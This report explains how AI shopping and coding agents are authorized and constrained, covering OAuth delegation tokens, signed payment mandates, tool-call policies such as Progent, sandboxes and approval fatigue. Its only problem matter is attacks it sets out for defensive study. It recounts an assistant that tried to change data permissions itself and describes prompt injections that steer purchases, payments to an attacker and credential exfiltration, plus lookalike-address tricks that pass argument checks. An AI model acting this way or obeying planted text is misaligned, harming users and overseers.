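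An AI provider's terms can also leave the user with risks that the product creates. In its cease-and-desist letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) claimed that Perplexity's terms and privacy notice gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while "disclaiming any responsibility for data security". Amazon was Perplexity's opponent and wrote the letter days before a lawsuit, so its summary may well be the least flattering reading of those documents. If the summary is right, a customer whose card details leaked through Perplexity's Assistant would have to overcome the disclaimer to recover anything from the company.

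A clause that makes the firm responsible for its assistant's purchases applies only between the firm and the operator. The toner supplier never signed it, so whether the $1,900 order binds the firm depends on authority and the other rules of contract formation. If the order does bind the firm, the clause determines whether the firm can recover the loss from the operator, and a liability limit can reduce the amount. If the assistant costs $20 a month and the operator's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, the firm could recover at most $240, even if the spending check was skipped because of the operator's own bug.

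A clause requiring supervision can conflict with how the product works and how it is advertised. An operator might require a firm's manager to review every order before the assistant places it, while advertising an assistant that handles orders unattended. If the product has no review screen, the manager can comply only by not using it. A court might still enforce the clause against a business, but the firm could cite the advertising to argue that the operator had promised something else.

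Courts do not enforce every clause. American courts generally ask whether the user had reasonable notice of online terms and did something to accept them, so terms behind a link that users did not have to open or click may not bind them. Courts can also refuse to enforce terms that are unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed on someone with little choice. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Consumers can't waive by agreement their rights under the federal law on electronic transfers, so an operator's terms could not remove the bank protections that the manager has at home. In the European Union, unfair terms that a business has not individually negotiated do not bind consumers. A firm buying office software gets much less of this protection and will often have to bear the $240.

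### Turning a term into a block

Amazon's contractual remedies against its customers are awkward to use. A customer who bought toner through the Assistant has paid for it, so Amazon would struggle to prove much loss. Amazon can close the account, but then it loses the customer. Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon closed the accounts of people who used the Assistant, but according to IAPP, Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts at first and then reversed course. Either way, the ban on undisclosed agents did not keep the Assistant out of the store.

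Amazon handled Meta's agent, Muse, differently. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that on September 20, 2026, twelve days after Muse launched, customers who sent it to Amazon began to see a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Amazon published no evidence for the claim about login details, and Meta says that Muse never sees them.

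The customer, not Meta, is a party to Amazon's Conditions of Use, so Amazon could cite a rule without suing anyone. A case under the CFAA would also have been less predictable, because Muse runs on a cloud computer that Meta supplies, which differs from the facts on which Perplexity won. Nor would robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website to avoid, have helped. The file identifies agents by name, and Meta had published no name for Muse. Software can also ignore the file.

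The notice took effect because Amazon's systems could distinguish Muse's sessions from those of ordinary shoppers and serve them a different page. Meta had said that Muse's browsing would "appear as your activity", and Amazon has not explained how it identified the sessions. A small toner shop could copy Amazon's ban into its own terms but would have no way of knowing which customers were agents.

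## How does a service know what the agent is allowed to do?

If a shop can't tell an agent from its customer, it can't know what the customer has allowed the agent to do. If the toner assistant logs in with the office manager's password, the supplier's website will accept any order the manager could place. The assistant can instead send the permission along with the request, in a form the supplier can check.

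### The confused deputy

Engineers knew long before AI agents that a program with broad rights can use them for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the output file, and the operating system let the compiler write over the bills.

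Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but no way to indicate which it was using for each file. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a particular file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file but couldn't give it one for the billing file, because the customer wouldn't have one.

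The same problem arises when an operator lets an AI agent borrow an administrator's account, which is a quick way to get a demonstration working. Vivek Vuppala, a product manager, describes a mild case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permissions itself. Nobody had attacked it, but a prompt injection could exploit the same weakness.

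### One request, step by step

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, removes the need to share a password. The user signs in to an authorization server, which issues a token, a piece of data that a program presents with each request. Suppose the toner supplier's ordering system supports OAuth and two of its extensions, though a real supplier's system might not.

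The manager signs in, which establishes who is asking but not what the assistant may do. The assistant's software then sends the authorization server the manager's token and one of its own, and asks for a new token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two results. With impersonation, the supplier can't tell the assistant from the manager. With delegation, the new token identifies both, so the supplier can apply stricter rules to the assistant and record which of them placed an order. The manager's token can also include a may_act field that identifies a program entitled to act for the manager, and the server can reject others.

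The token also has to limit what the assistant can do. OAuth's usual "scope" is a short label such as "orders", which might let the assistant place any order. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets a program send structured details instead. In its example, a payment request specifies €123.50, Merchant A and the merchant's account number. The authorization server asks the user to consent to those details, and it must refuse a request containing a field it doesn't recognise. A carelessly written request can still cover too much. If a program lists "read" and "write" in the same entry as "contacts" and "photos", it is requesting all four combinations. To request only read access to contacts and write access to photos, it has to send two entries.

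The finished token for the toner order might contain these fields:

| Field | In the toner order | What it tells the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| sub | the office manager | whose rights the request relies on |
| act | the toner assistant | which program is using them |
| aud | the supplier's ordering system | where the token works |
| exp | ten minutes from now | when it stops working |
| authorization_details | one order, two cartridges, at most $180 | what it permits |

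The supplier's system then verifies the server's signature, the destination and the expiry time, and compares the order with the permitted details. It rejects a $360 order. The supplier also has to keep a record of which orders it has filled, because the assistant could present the same token again before it expires. In the design described in Biometric Update, the system accepts each confirmed request only once. If the reply gets lost and the assistant tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

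Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token. The tokens in Jones and colleagues' examples last between a minute and an hour. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that giving agents long-lived keys is often the fastest way to get them running, and that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds one can use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

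Revoking a token is harder. If the manager changes their mind after five minutes, the authorization server can cancel the token, but a supplier that checks only the signature and expiry time won't find out. The supplier would have to ask the server about the token each time, through a procedure called introspection. Cancelling the manager's original token may not help either. Jones and colleagues specify that exchanging tokens does not tightly link the old one to the new one, so whether cancelling one also cancels the other depends on the system.

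### Whose rights should count

Once a token identifies both the manager and the assistant, the service has to decide whose rights to apply. The safest general answer is the overlap:

effective rights = the agent's own grant ∩ the user's rights

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in both sets. Suppose a firm's assistant can read every department's folders and order toner, while an intern can read only the sales folder. If only the assistant's permissions counted, the intern could get the payroll file through the assistant, which is the confused deputy problem again. An assistant working for the finance director could wire money if only the user's permissions counted, even though the operator built it to read files and order toner. Requiring both the assistant and the user to have permission prevents both problems. The Token Exchange standard allows this rule but doesn't require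 it, so the firm has to build it into the authorization server or the services themselves.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends letting the services that hold the data decide what an agent may access. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes AWS's example for AgentCore, a platform for running agents. Sales and finance staff use the same agent to look up customer information. When an employee signs in, the system adds the employee's department to a token. AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent, and the department information can then go to each service the agent queries. The database returns only that department's records, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules. Because these services control access, a prompt injection can't make the agent show finance records to a salesperson.

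AWS's engineers write that no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass these boundaries. That is believable for records the employee isn't allowed to access, as long as every service enforces the rules correctly. The document search in the example is weaker because it filters results at the application layer, and AWS recommends separate document stores for customers who need stricter isolation. The boundaries also don't prevent misuse of the access the employee does have. If the agent can send email, an injected instruction could make it send the sales team's contracts to a competitor, since a salesperson is allowed to read contracts and send email.

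Some tasks need permissions outside the overlap. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that customers had no right to access, so a strict overlap would have blocked the statistics as well as the attack. An office assistant has the same problem if it must check an order against a budget that the person asking isn't allowed to see. Giving that job to a separate service with one narrow permission is probably better than widening the assistant's rights. Vuppala's design does this for access changes. The assistant can only file a request, and a separate service makes the change after reading the approver's decision from the workflow record.

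### When one agent hands work to another

The toner assistant might ask another company's agent to compare prices, and that agent might ask a third to check delivery dates. Each hand-over should narrow the permission, so that the price agent can read the supplier's catalogue but not place orders. Otherwise every agent in the chain has the assistant's full rights, and an attacker can target the least secure agent to get them.

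Token Exchange can record such a chain by nesting the earlier actors inside the current one. The standard treats the earlier actors as "informational only", so services must ignore them when deciding on access. A supplier that distrusts the price agent could see it in the token's history but, under the standard, couldn't refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server may issue a token with narrower permissions at each step, but it doesn't have to.

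It can also be hard to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. A program can check that $180 is less than $500, but it can't easily check whether "printer supplies" is narrower than "office consumables". Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary sets of details, because their meaning depends on the service. With money, some system also has to keep a running total for the whole chain, because several smaller limits can add up to more than the original one. If the assistant can spend $500 and gives two other agents $300 each, together they can spend $600.

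Proposals to fill these gaps are still drafts. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record a chain of actors across successive token exchanges, because the existing standard has no common rules for preserving or validating one. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to make different kinds of token describe delegated actors consistently.

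NIST's work on agent identity is also unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, outlined a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On October 27, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post led by Booth (2026). They include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and separating what it may do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Several of the principles are needed together to stop a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its access.

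NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

### Signed payment mandates

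A purchase involves more parties than a database query, since the merchant, the company that holds the card details and perhaps a card network must all rely on the same instruction. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of signed document, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the company that holds the card details, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. According to UCP, a related standard for online checkout, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

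If the manager is present, the merchant signs the final basket and the manager sees it on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. The manager approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the resulting signature covers that exact basket. If the assistant changes the basket afterwards, the merchant's check fails.

If the manager will be away, they approve "open" mandates beforehand. These contain conditions, such as a particular cartridge and a maximum price, and a cryptographic key that ties them to the assistant. When the assistant finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets every condition in the open checkout mandate. The company that holds the card details checks the payment conditions. Both must use ordinary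 code for these checks, even if they otherwise deal with customers through AI agents.

The company behind the agent may sign in the manager's place. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company to sign with its own key after the user approves. The merchant then has to trust the company's account of what the user approved.

The merchant may also never see the firm's $500 limit. AP2 puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the merchant's payment processor but not necessarily to the merchant. The mandate might therefore be less useful than expected in a dispute over apparent authority, which depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe the agent was allowed to do.

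AP2 relies partly on the agent to prevent repeat purchases. The agent must not use the same open mandates for another basket unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so companies that verify mandates would be wise to keep their own record of the ones they have accepted. The specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, or how to use mandates to resolve a dispute.

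American Express and Mastercard were among more than 60 firms that supported the launch of Google's payment protocol, AP2, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In the current design, the company that holds the card details may send the payment mandate to the card network and receive a limited-use payment token. The card's issuer can also require the user to confirm the purchase through existing security checks. Support at launch is weak evidence that card networks verify mandates on everyday purchases. The rules may also still change. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and working groups there are still standardizing it.

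### What a valid credential cannot prove

AP2's documentation promises "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". A valid mandate shows that someone with a trusted key approved certain conditions and that the purchase met them, but not that the manager wanted this purchase.

The assistant drafts the mandate's conditions, and the specification leaves open how the assistant turns a conversation into a mandate. If the manager asks for "the usual toner" and the assistant drafts "any black cartridge under $500", a manager in a hurry may well approve it. Every later check compares the purchase with the assistant's version of the request.

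A dishonest seller can exploit loose conditions without forging anything. Hidden text on a product page could lead the assistant to buy a poor cartridge for $490, and both mandates would pass. Specifying an exact product number and a $200 maximum would give the seller much less to exploit, but the assistant would then buy nothing whenever that cartridge was out of stock.

Circumstances can also change after the manager approves the mandate. If a colleague finds a box of toner in the cupboard on Tuesday, the conditions approved on Monday still allow the purchase until they expire or someone cancels them. AP2 lets a merchant that is unsure about an order send it back to the user for confirmation, but a merchant with a valid mandate has little reason to do so, other than to avoid the cost of a possible return.

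## How does software check an action against rules?

A merchant that verifies a payment mandate checks an order after it has left the firm's systems. The operator of the toner assistant can check the order earlier, after the assistant requests it but before the function that places it runs. How well this works depends on where the operator puts the check and what the rules cover.

### The enforcement point

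The enforcement point is where software allows or refuses an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) judges such checks by requirements that J. P. Anderson set out for the US Air Force in 1972. The check must run every time, be safe from tampering by anything it controls, and be small enough for someone to verify. Security engineers call a check that meets these requirements a reference monitor.

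The toner assistant could break each of them. If it can use a web browser as well as the place_order function, it can buy toner on a website without triggering a rule about place_order. If it can edit the file that holds the policy, it can raise its own limit. And if a language model decides whether to allow an order, nobody can verify in advance what it will decide.

Working systems have gaps of this kind. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks and pauses the agent until a separate gateway has ruled on the call. The system blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's own test set, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls and added about 8 milliseconds per call. But it doesn't cover calls made outside the software it is attached to. A check can also start too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that a project's settings file could make Claude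 Code run a command at startup, before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by reading the file only after that decision.

The check also depends on information from other systems. *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address. The monitor would then follow its rule correctly and still approve the wrong recipient.

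### Telling the agent or removing the tool

An operator could instead list the permitted tools in the agent's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared that approach with a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that hides tools outside the agent's role. The test had 200 tasks, each designed so that the most relevant tool was forbidden. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. Each model had to pick a tool, and the table shows the share of tasks in which it picked a forbidden one.

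| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | Permitted tools listed in the instructions | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the agent names a tool it was never shown. The other figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the models weren't free to decline and the tasks were meant to tempt them. The models were also small or inexpensive, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

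Uppala then let the models choose whether to call a tool. When the permitted tools couldn't satisfy a request, Qwen made no call 35% of the time if its instructions listed the permitted tools, and 86% of the time if the other tools were hidden. On ordinary requests, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%, compared with showing every tool and giving no instructions.

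Hiding tools can't limit the cost of the toner order. The assistant needs place_order to buy toner, and a filter that checks only tool names treats a $180 order the same as a $1,900 one.

### Tool-call rules and sandboxes

A tool-call rule checks the function an agent has requested and its arguments. A sandbox instead limits what running code can reach. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agents on Linux, can restrict which folders a program reads, where it writes and which network ports it uses. It can also restrict which system calls the program makes, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a simpler sandbox for Claude Code, with one boundary around files and another around network connections.

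Suppose an agent asks to run a script called sales_report.py. A tool-call rule might allow the script by name, without being able to detect that it also copies a file of passwords. A sandbox that blocks access to the password file prevents the copying. A tool-call rule works better for the toner order, because the sandbox has to let the assistant connect to the supplier and normally can't distinguish a cheap order from an expensive one once the connection is open.

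A sandbox is especially useful when a harmful request comes from an authorized user. In a test that InfoQ describes, a phishing message led an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A rule allowing any request from an authorized user would have permitted this. Limits on file access and outgoing connections could have blocked it without anyone having to judge whether the request was genuine.

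*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if a skill (an add-on that an agent can run) gets unrestricted access to the command line or reaches an unfiltered channel.

Newer designs try to combine the benefits of both. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls while a tool is running, so it can block one harmful file access and let the rest of the script continue. When its preset profile doesn't cover a request, a language model decides whether to allow it. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the sandbox's inputs and outputs, where it covers every channel and not only the actions the agent declares. It can also hold an effect, such as an outgoing email, and release it later. If it refuses the effect, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the email had been sent.

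### A Progent policy for the toner order

Progent is a well-documented system for writing and applying tool-call rules. As Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define it, a policy is a list of rules of this form:

effect tool when { conditions }, fallback

The effect is either "allow" or "forbid". The conditions concern the call's arguments and can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. If Progent refuses the call, the fallback can end the run, ask the user or return a message. By default, the agent gets a message with the reason, so it can try something else.

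The notation varies between products. Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing valid data, while Microsoft's toolkit accepts YAML, Rego and Cedar. In a simplified notation, a policy for the toner order might be:

```
forbid place_order when { subscription = true }

allow place_order when {
    supplier = "regular supplier" and
    item in ["toner A", "toner B"] and
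    total <= 500 and
    ship_to = "office"
}
```

When the assistant calls place_order, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the forbid rules first. If one matches, it refuses the call. Otherwise, it tests the allow rules. If one matches, the call runs, and if none does, Progent refuses it.

Suppose the assistant orders two toner A cartridges for $180, delivered to the office, with no subscription. The forbid rule doesn't match and the allow rule does, so the order goes through.

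The assistant then finds the same cartridge on a $40 monthly subscription and tries to order it. The call meets every condition of the allow rule, but it also matches the forbid rule, which takes precedence. Progent blocks the call and returns the reason, so the assistant can go back to a one-off order.

Now suppose the assistant orders two toner B cartridges for $180. Progent allows the call for the same reasons as the first one, but toner B fits the discarded printer, so the firm has bought toner it can't use. Progent applied the policy correctly, but the rule still listed toner B because whoever wrote it copied the item list from the past year's orders.

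The conditions also cover only the current call, so after a $180 order the policy would still allow one for $360. To enforce a running total, something has to lower the limit to $320 after the first order.

Conditions can also be too easy to satisfy. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran 33 variants of harmful calls against four checks of increasing strictness:

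| What the check examined | Harmful variants it would admit |
|---|---|
| Tool name only | 27 of 33 |
| Arguments, with simple tests | 18 of 33 |
| Arguments, with hardened tests | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus limits on confidential data | 1 of 33 |

The variants used tricks such as adding an extra recipient to a list or using an address that resembles an approved one. For example, a rule that accepts any email address ending in "firm.com" also accepts one ending in "notfirm.com". Two small open models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the strictest check let through 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks. The attacks that got through put harmful content in permitted actions, such as a phishing link in an allowed email. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking can't stop these attacks.

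### Fixed rules and task rules

An operator usually wants some rules to apply to every task and others only to the current one. Progent calls the rules for every task a generic policy and checks them first. If a generic rule matches the tool call, its result is final, so a task's own policy can't override a generic rule that forbids the call. If no generic rule matches, the task's policy applies.

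The procedure that Shi and colleagues print doesn't support their stronger claim that the two policies together never allow more than the generic policy alone. If the generic policy has no rule about email, a request to send an email passes to the task policy, which may allow it. A generic allow rule is also final, so the task policy can't restrict what it allows.

The operator should therefore write the $500 ceiling as a generic rule that forbids orders above $500, and leave smaller orders to the task policy. If the generic rule instead allowed orders up to $500, it would let through a $450 order for headphones even if the task policy permitted only toner. The $1,900 order would match no generic rule and go to the task policy, which might allow it.

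### How a model drafts and updates the policy

People won't write a new policy by hand for every routine task, such as ordering toner, so Progent has a language model write it. The model receives the list of tools and the user's request, excludes the tools that the task doesn't need and limits the arguments of the rest. At this stage it hasn't read any web pages or emails, so text that an attacker has hidden in them can't influence it. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless.

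Sometimes an agent discovers what it needs only as it works. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for Alice's email, but after opening it, the agent learns that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Progent therefore considers an update after each tool call. The model first decides whether the call could require one, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. An attacker's text could influence this draft, so a separate program compares it with the old policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed replacement, the update is safe to apply automatically when:

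A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update counts as narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Progent can't try every possible call, so it uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update. Otherwise the update is an expansion, and a person or a preset rule has to approve it.

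Lowering the toner limit from $500 to $320 is a narrowing. Adding a second delivery address is an expansion, because the solver can find an order to that address that the old policy would have refused. Replacing the regular supplier with a different one is also an expansion, even though the number of suppliers stays the same.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow between approvals. A planted instruction might cause the model to propose a new address, but the attacker gains nothing unless the proposal is approved.

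The guarantee depends on how good the initial policy is. If the model's first draft is as loose as the mandate for any black cartridge, later versions can stay that loose without the solver flagging them, because it only compares policies with each other. A mistaken approval causes a similar problem, since the wider policy becomes the baseline for later comparisons.

### What the tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of AgentDojo cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled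 those of the tools the task needed.

These results are weaker evidence for monotonic confinement than they seem. To represent a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the solver never stopped anything. The improvement came from default deny and the model's skill at drafting policies. The first policy, with no updates, lowered the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings, and having a person review the first policy and each expansion brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read.

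The agent and the policy writer were both the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now very old. Newer models may write better policies, but they may also resist more attacks on their own, leaving fewer for Progent to block. Against Claude Sonnet 4, for example, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

The tests also left out attacks that stay within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues removed two travel attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. A seller who persuades the toner assistant to buy a poor $490 cartridge is doing something similar. Progent does not deal with harmful text, such as a misleading summary, or with agents that work by clicking on a screen.

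Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, a good result for a weak model. But the agent completed only 27% of its tasks while under attack, down from 45%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. An attack designed to fool the policy writer did no better than the standard one, though the researchers acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. They work for a company that builds security tools of this type, which makes their account of the drawbacks more convincing.

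### How reliable are rules that a model writes?

Each rule in AgentSpec, another rule language, has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a rule that runs before a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. Unlike Progent, AgentSpec steps in only when a rule's conditions hold, so an action that no rule covers goes ahead.

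With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped a household robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks it was given. Without AgentSpec, the robot had completed 79% of the tasks in one hazardous category. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Hand-written rules also caught over 90% of unsafe code and kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight scenarios tested.

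Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56% (the share of blocked actions that really were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked). That recall implies a miss rate of about 29%. But they also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would make it the recall and put the miss rate under 5%. The two miss rates are so far apart that neither deserves much confidence.

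A rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine. A rule about dangerous pouring banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. In the driving test, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, but one rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

Models also make mistakes with ordinary office permissions. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when a model wrote policies in a single attempt, 62.5% of those meant to refuse access were wrong. Of the policies that should have depended on who owned a record, 60% left that condition out. A typical error gave access to any nurse instead of only the assigned nurse. Policies with these errors can still be valid code, so a syntax check won't catch the mistakes.

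Software can catch some other errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn companies' written policies into rules, then automatically compared each rule with the definitions of the available tools. This comparison repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One clause required customers to authenticate before any action. The model's version blocked every tool, including those that perform authentication, until the customer had authenticated, so no conversation could have started.

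A rule can pass that comparison and still be bad, so Yu and colleagues also replay the rules over recordings of an agent that worked without them. During development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had done its job properly. Replays are good for finding rules that are too strict, but less useful for finding rules that are too loose, unless someone has already marked which recorded calls were harmful.

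### Requests that leave the details open

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with an open model from Google's Gemma family in both roles. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still worked, nine involved the same user request, "pay the bill, like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so the policy couldn't restrict the payment to a specific one, and it allowed the attacker's account number.

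Their own system, NOMOS, has a fixed rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account and completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks, but with only 16 tasks, its lead over Progent could be due to chance. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows.

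Open-ended requests may be more common in practice than in the tests. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer set of tasks, was created because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan will therefore look better on AgentDojo than it would in many offices. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user had specified. Only 18 stated both the action and its details, 30 left details open, and 12 left the action itself open.

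Software can check where each detail of an action came from, accepting an address from the firm's own directory but not one from a stranger's email. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested this on 50 attacks in which the wrong detail came from a trusted source, as when an agent sends a contract to a real colleague who has nothing to do with it. Checking the source alone stopped none of them. The paper's method, which also compares each detail with what the user asked for, stopped all 50. A stricter design also stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks.

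A trusted source doesn't settle the toner order either, because the firm's own purchase records list both toner A and toner B.

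## Can a person or a second model judge what rules cannot?

When a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", no rule written in advance can fully settle which branches it may delete. "Old" could mean untouched for a month or already merged into the main project. The user might mean only their own branches or their colleagues' as well. A rule that forbids all deletions would block the request, and one that allows them all would put everyone's work at risk.

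*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so both the agent and the permission check have to infer it from context. Operators usually deal with this by asking the user to approve each doubtful action or by having a second language model decide.

### Approval fatigue

The user knows best what their request meant, but people who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards on the same coding agent, one that prompts for approval five times and one that does so hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless prompt, the reviewer is approving out of habit, so the guard that prompts more often can give worse protection.

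Programmers describe much the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their own care, so the real figures may be worse. Still, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

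Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavier users hear about more incidents.

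The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the command doesn't show what the script contains.

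Many people respond to all this by weakening the check. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

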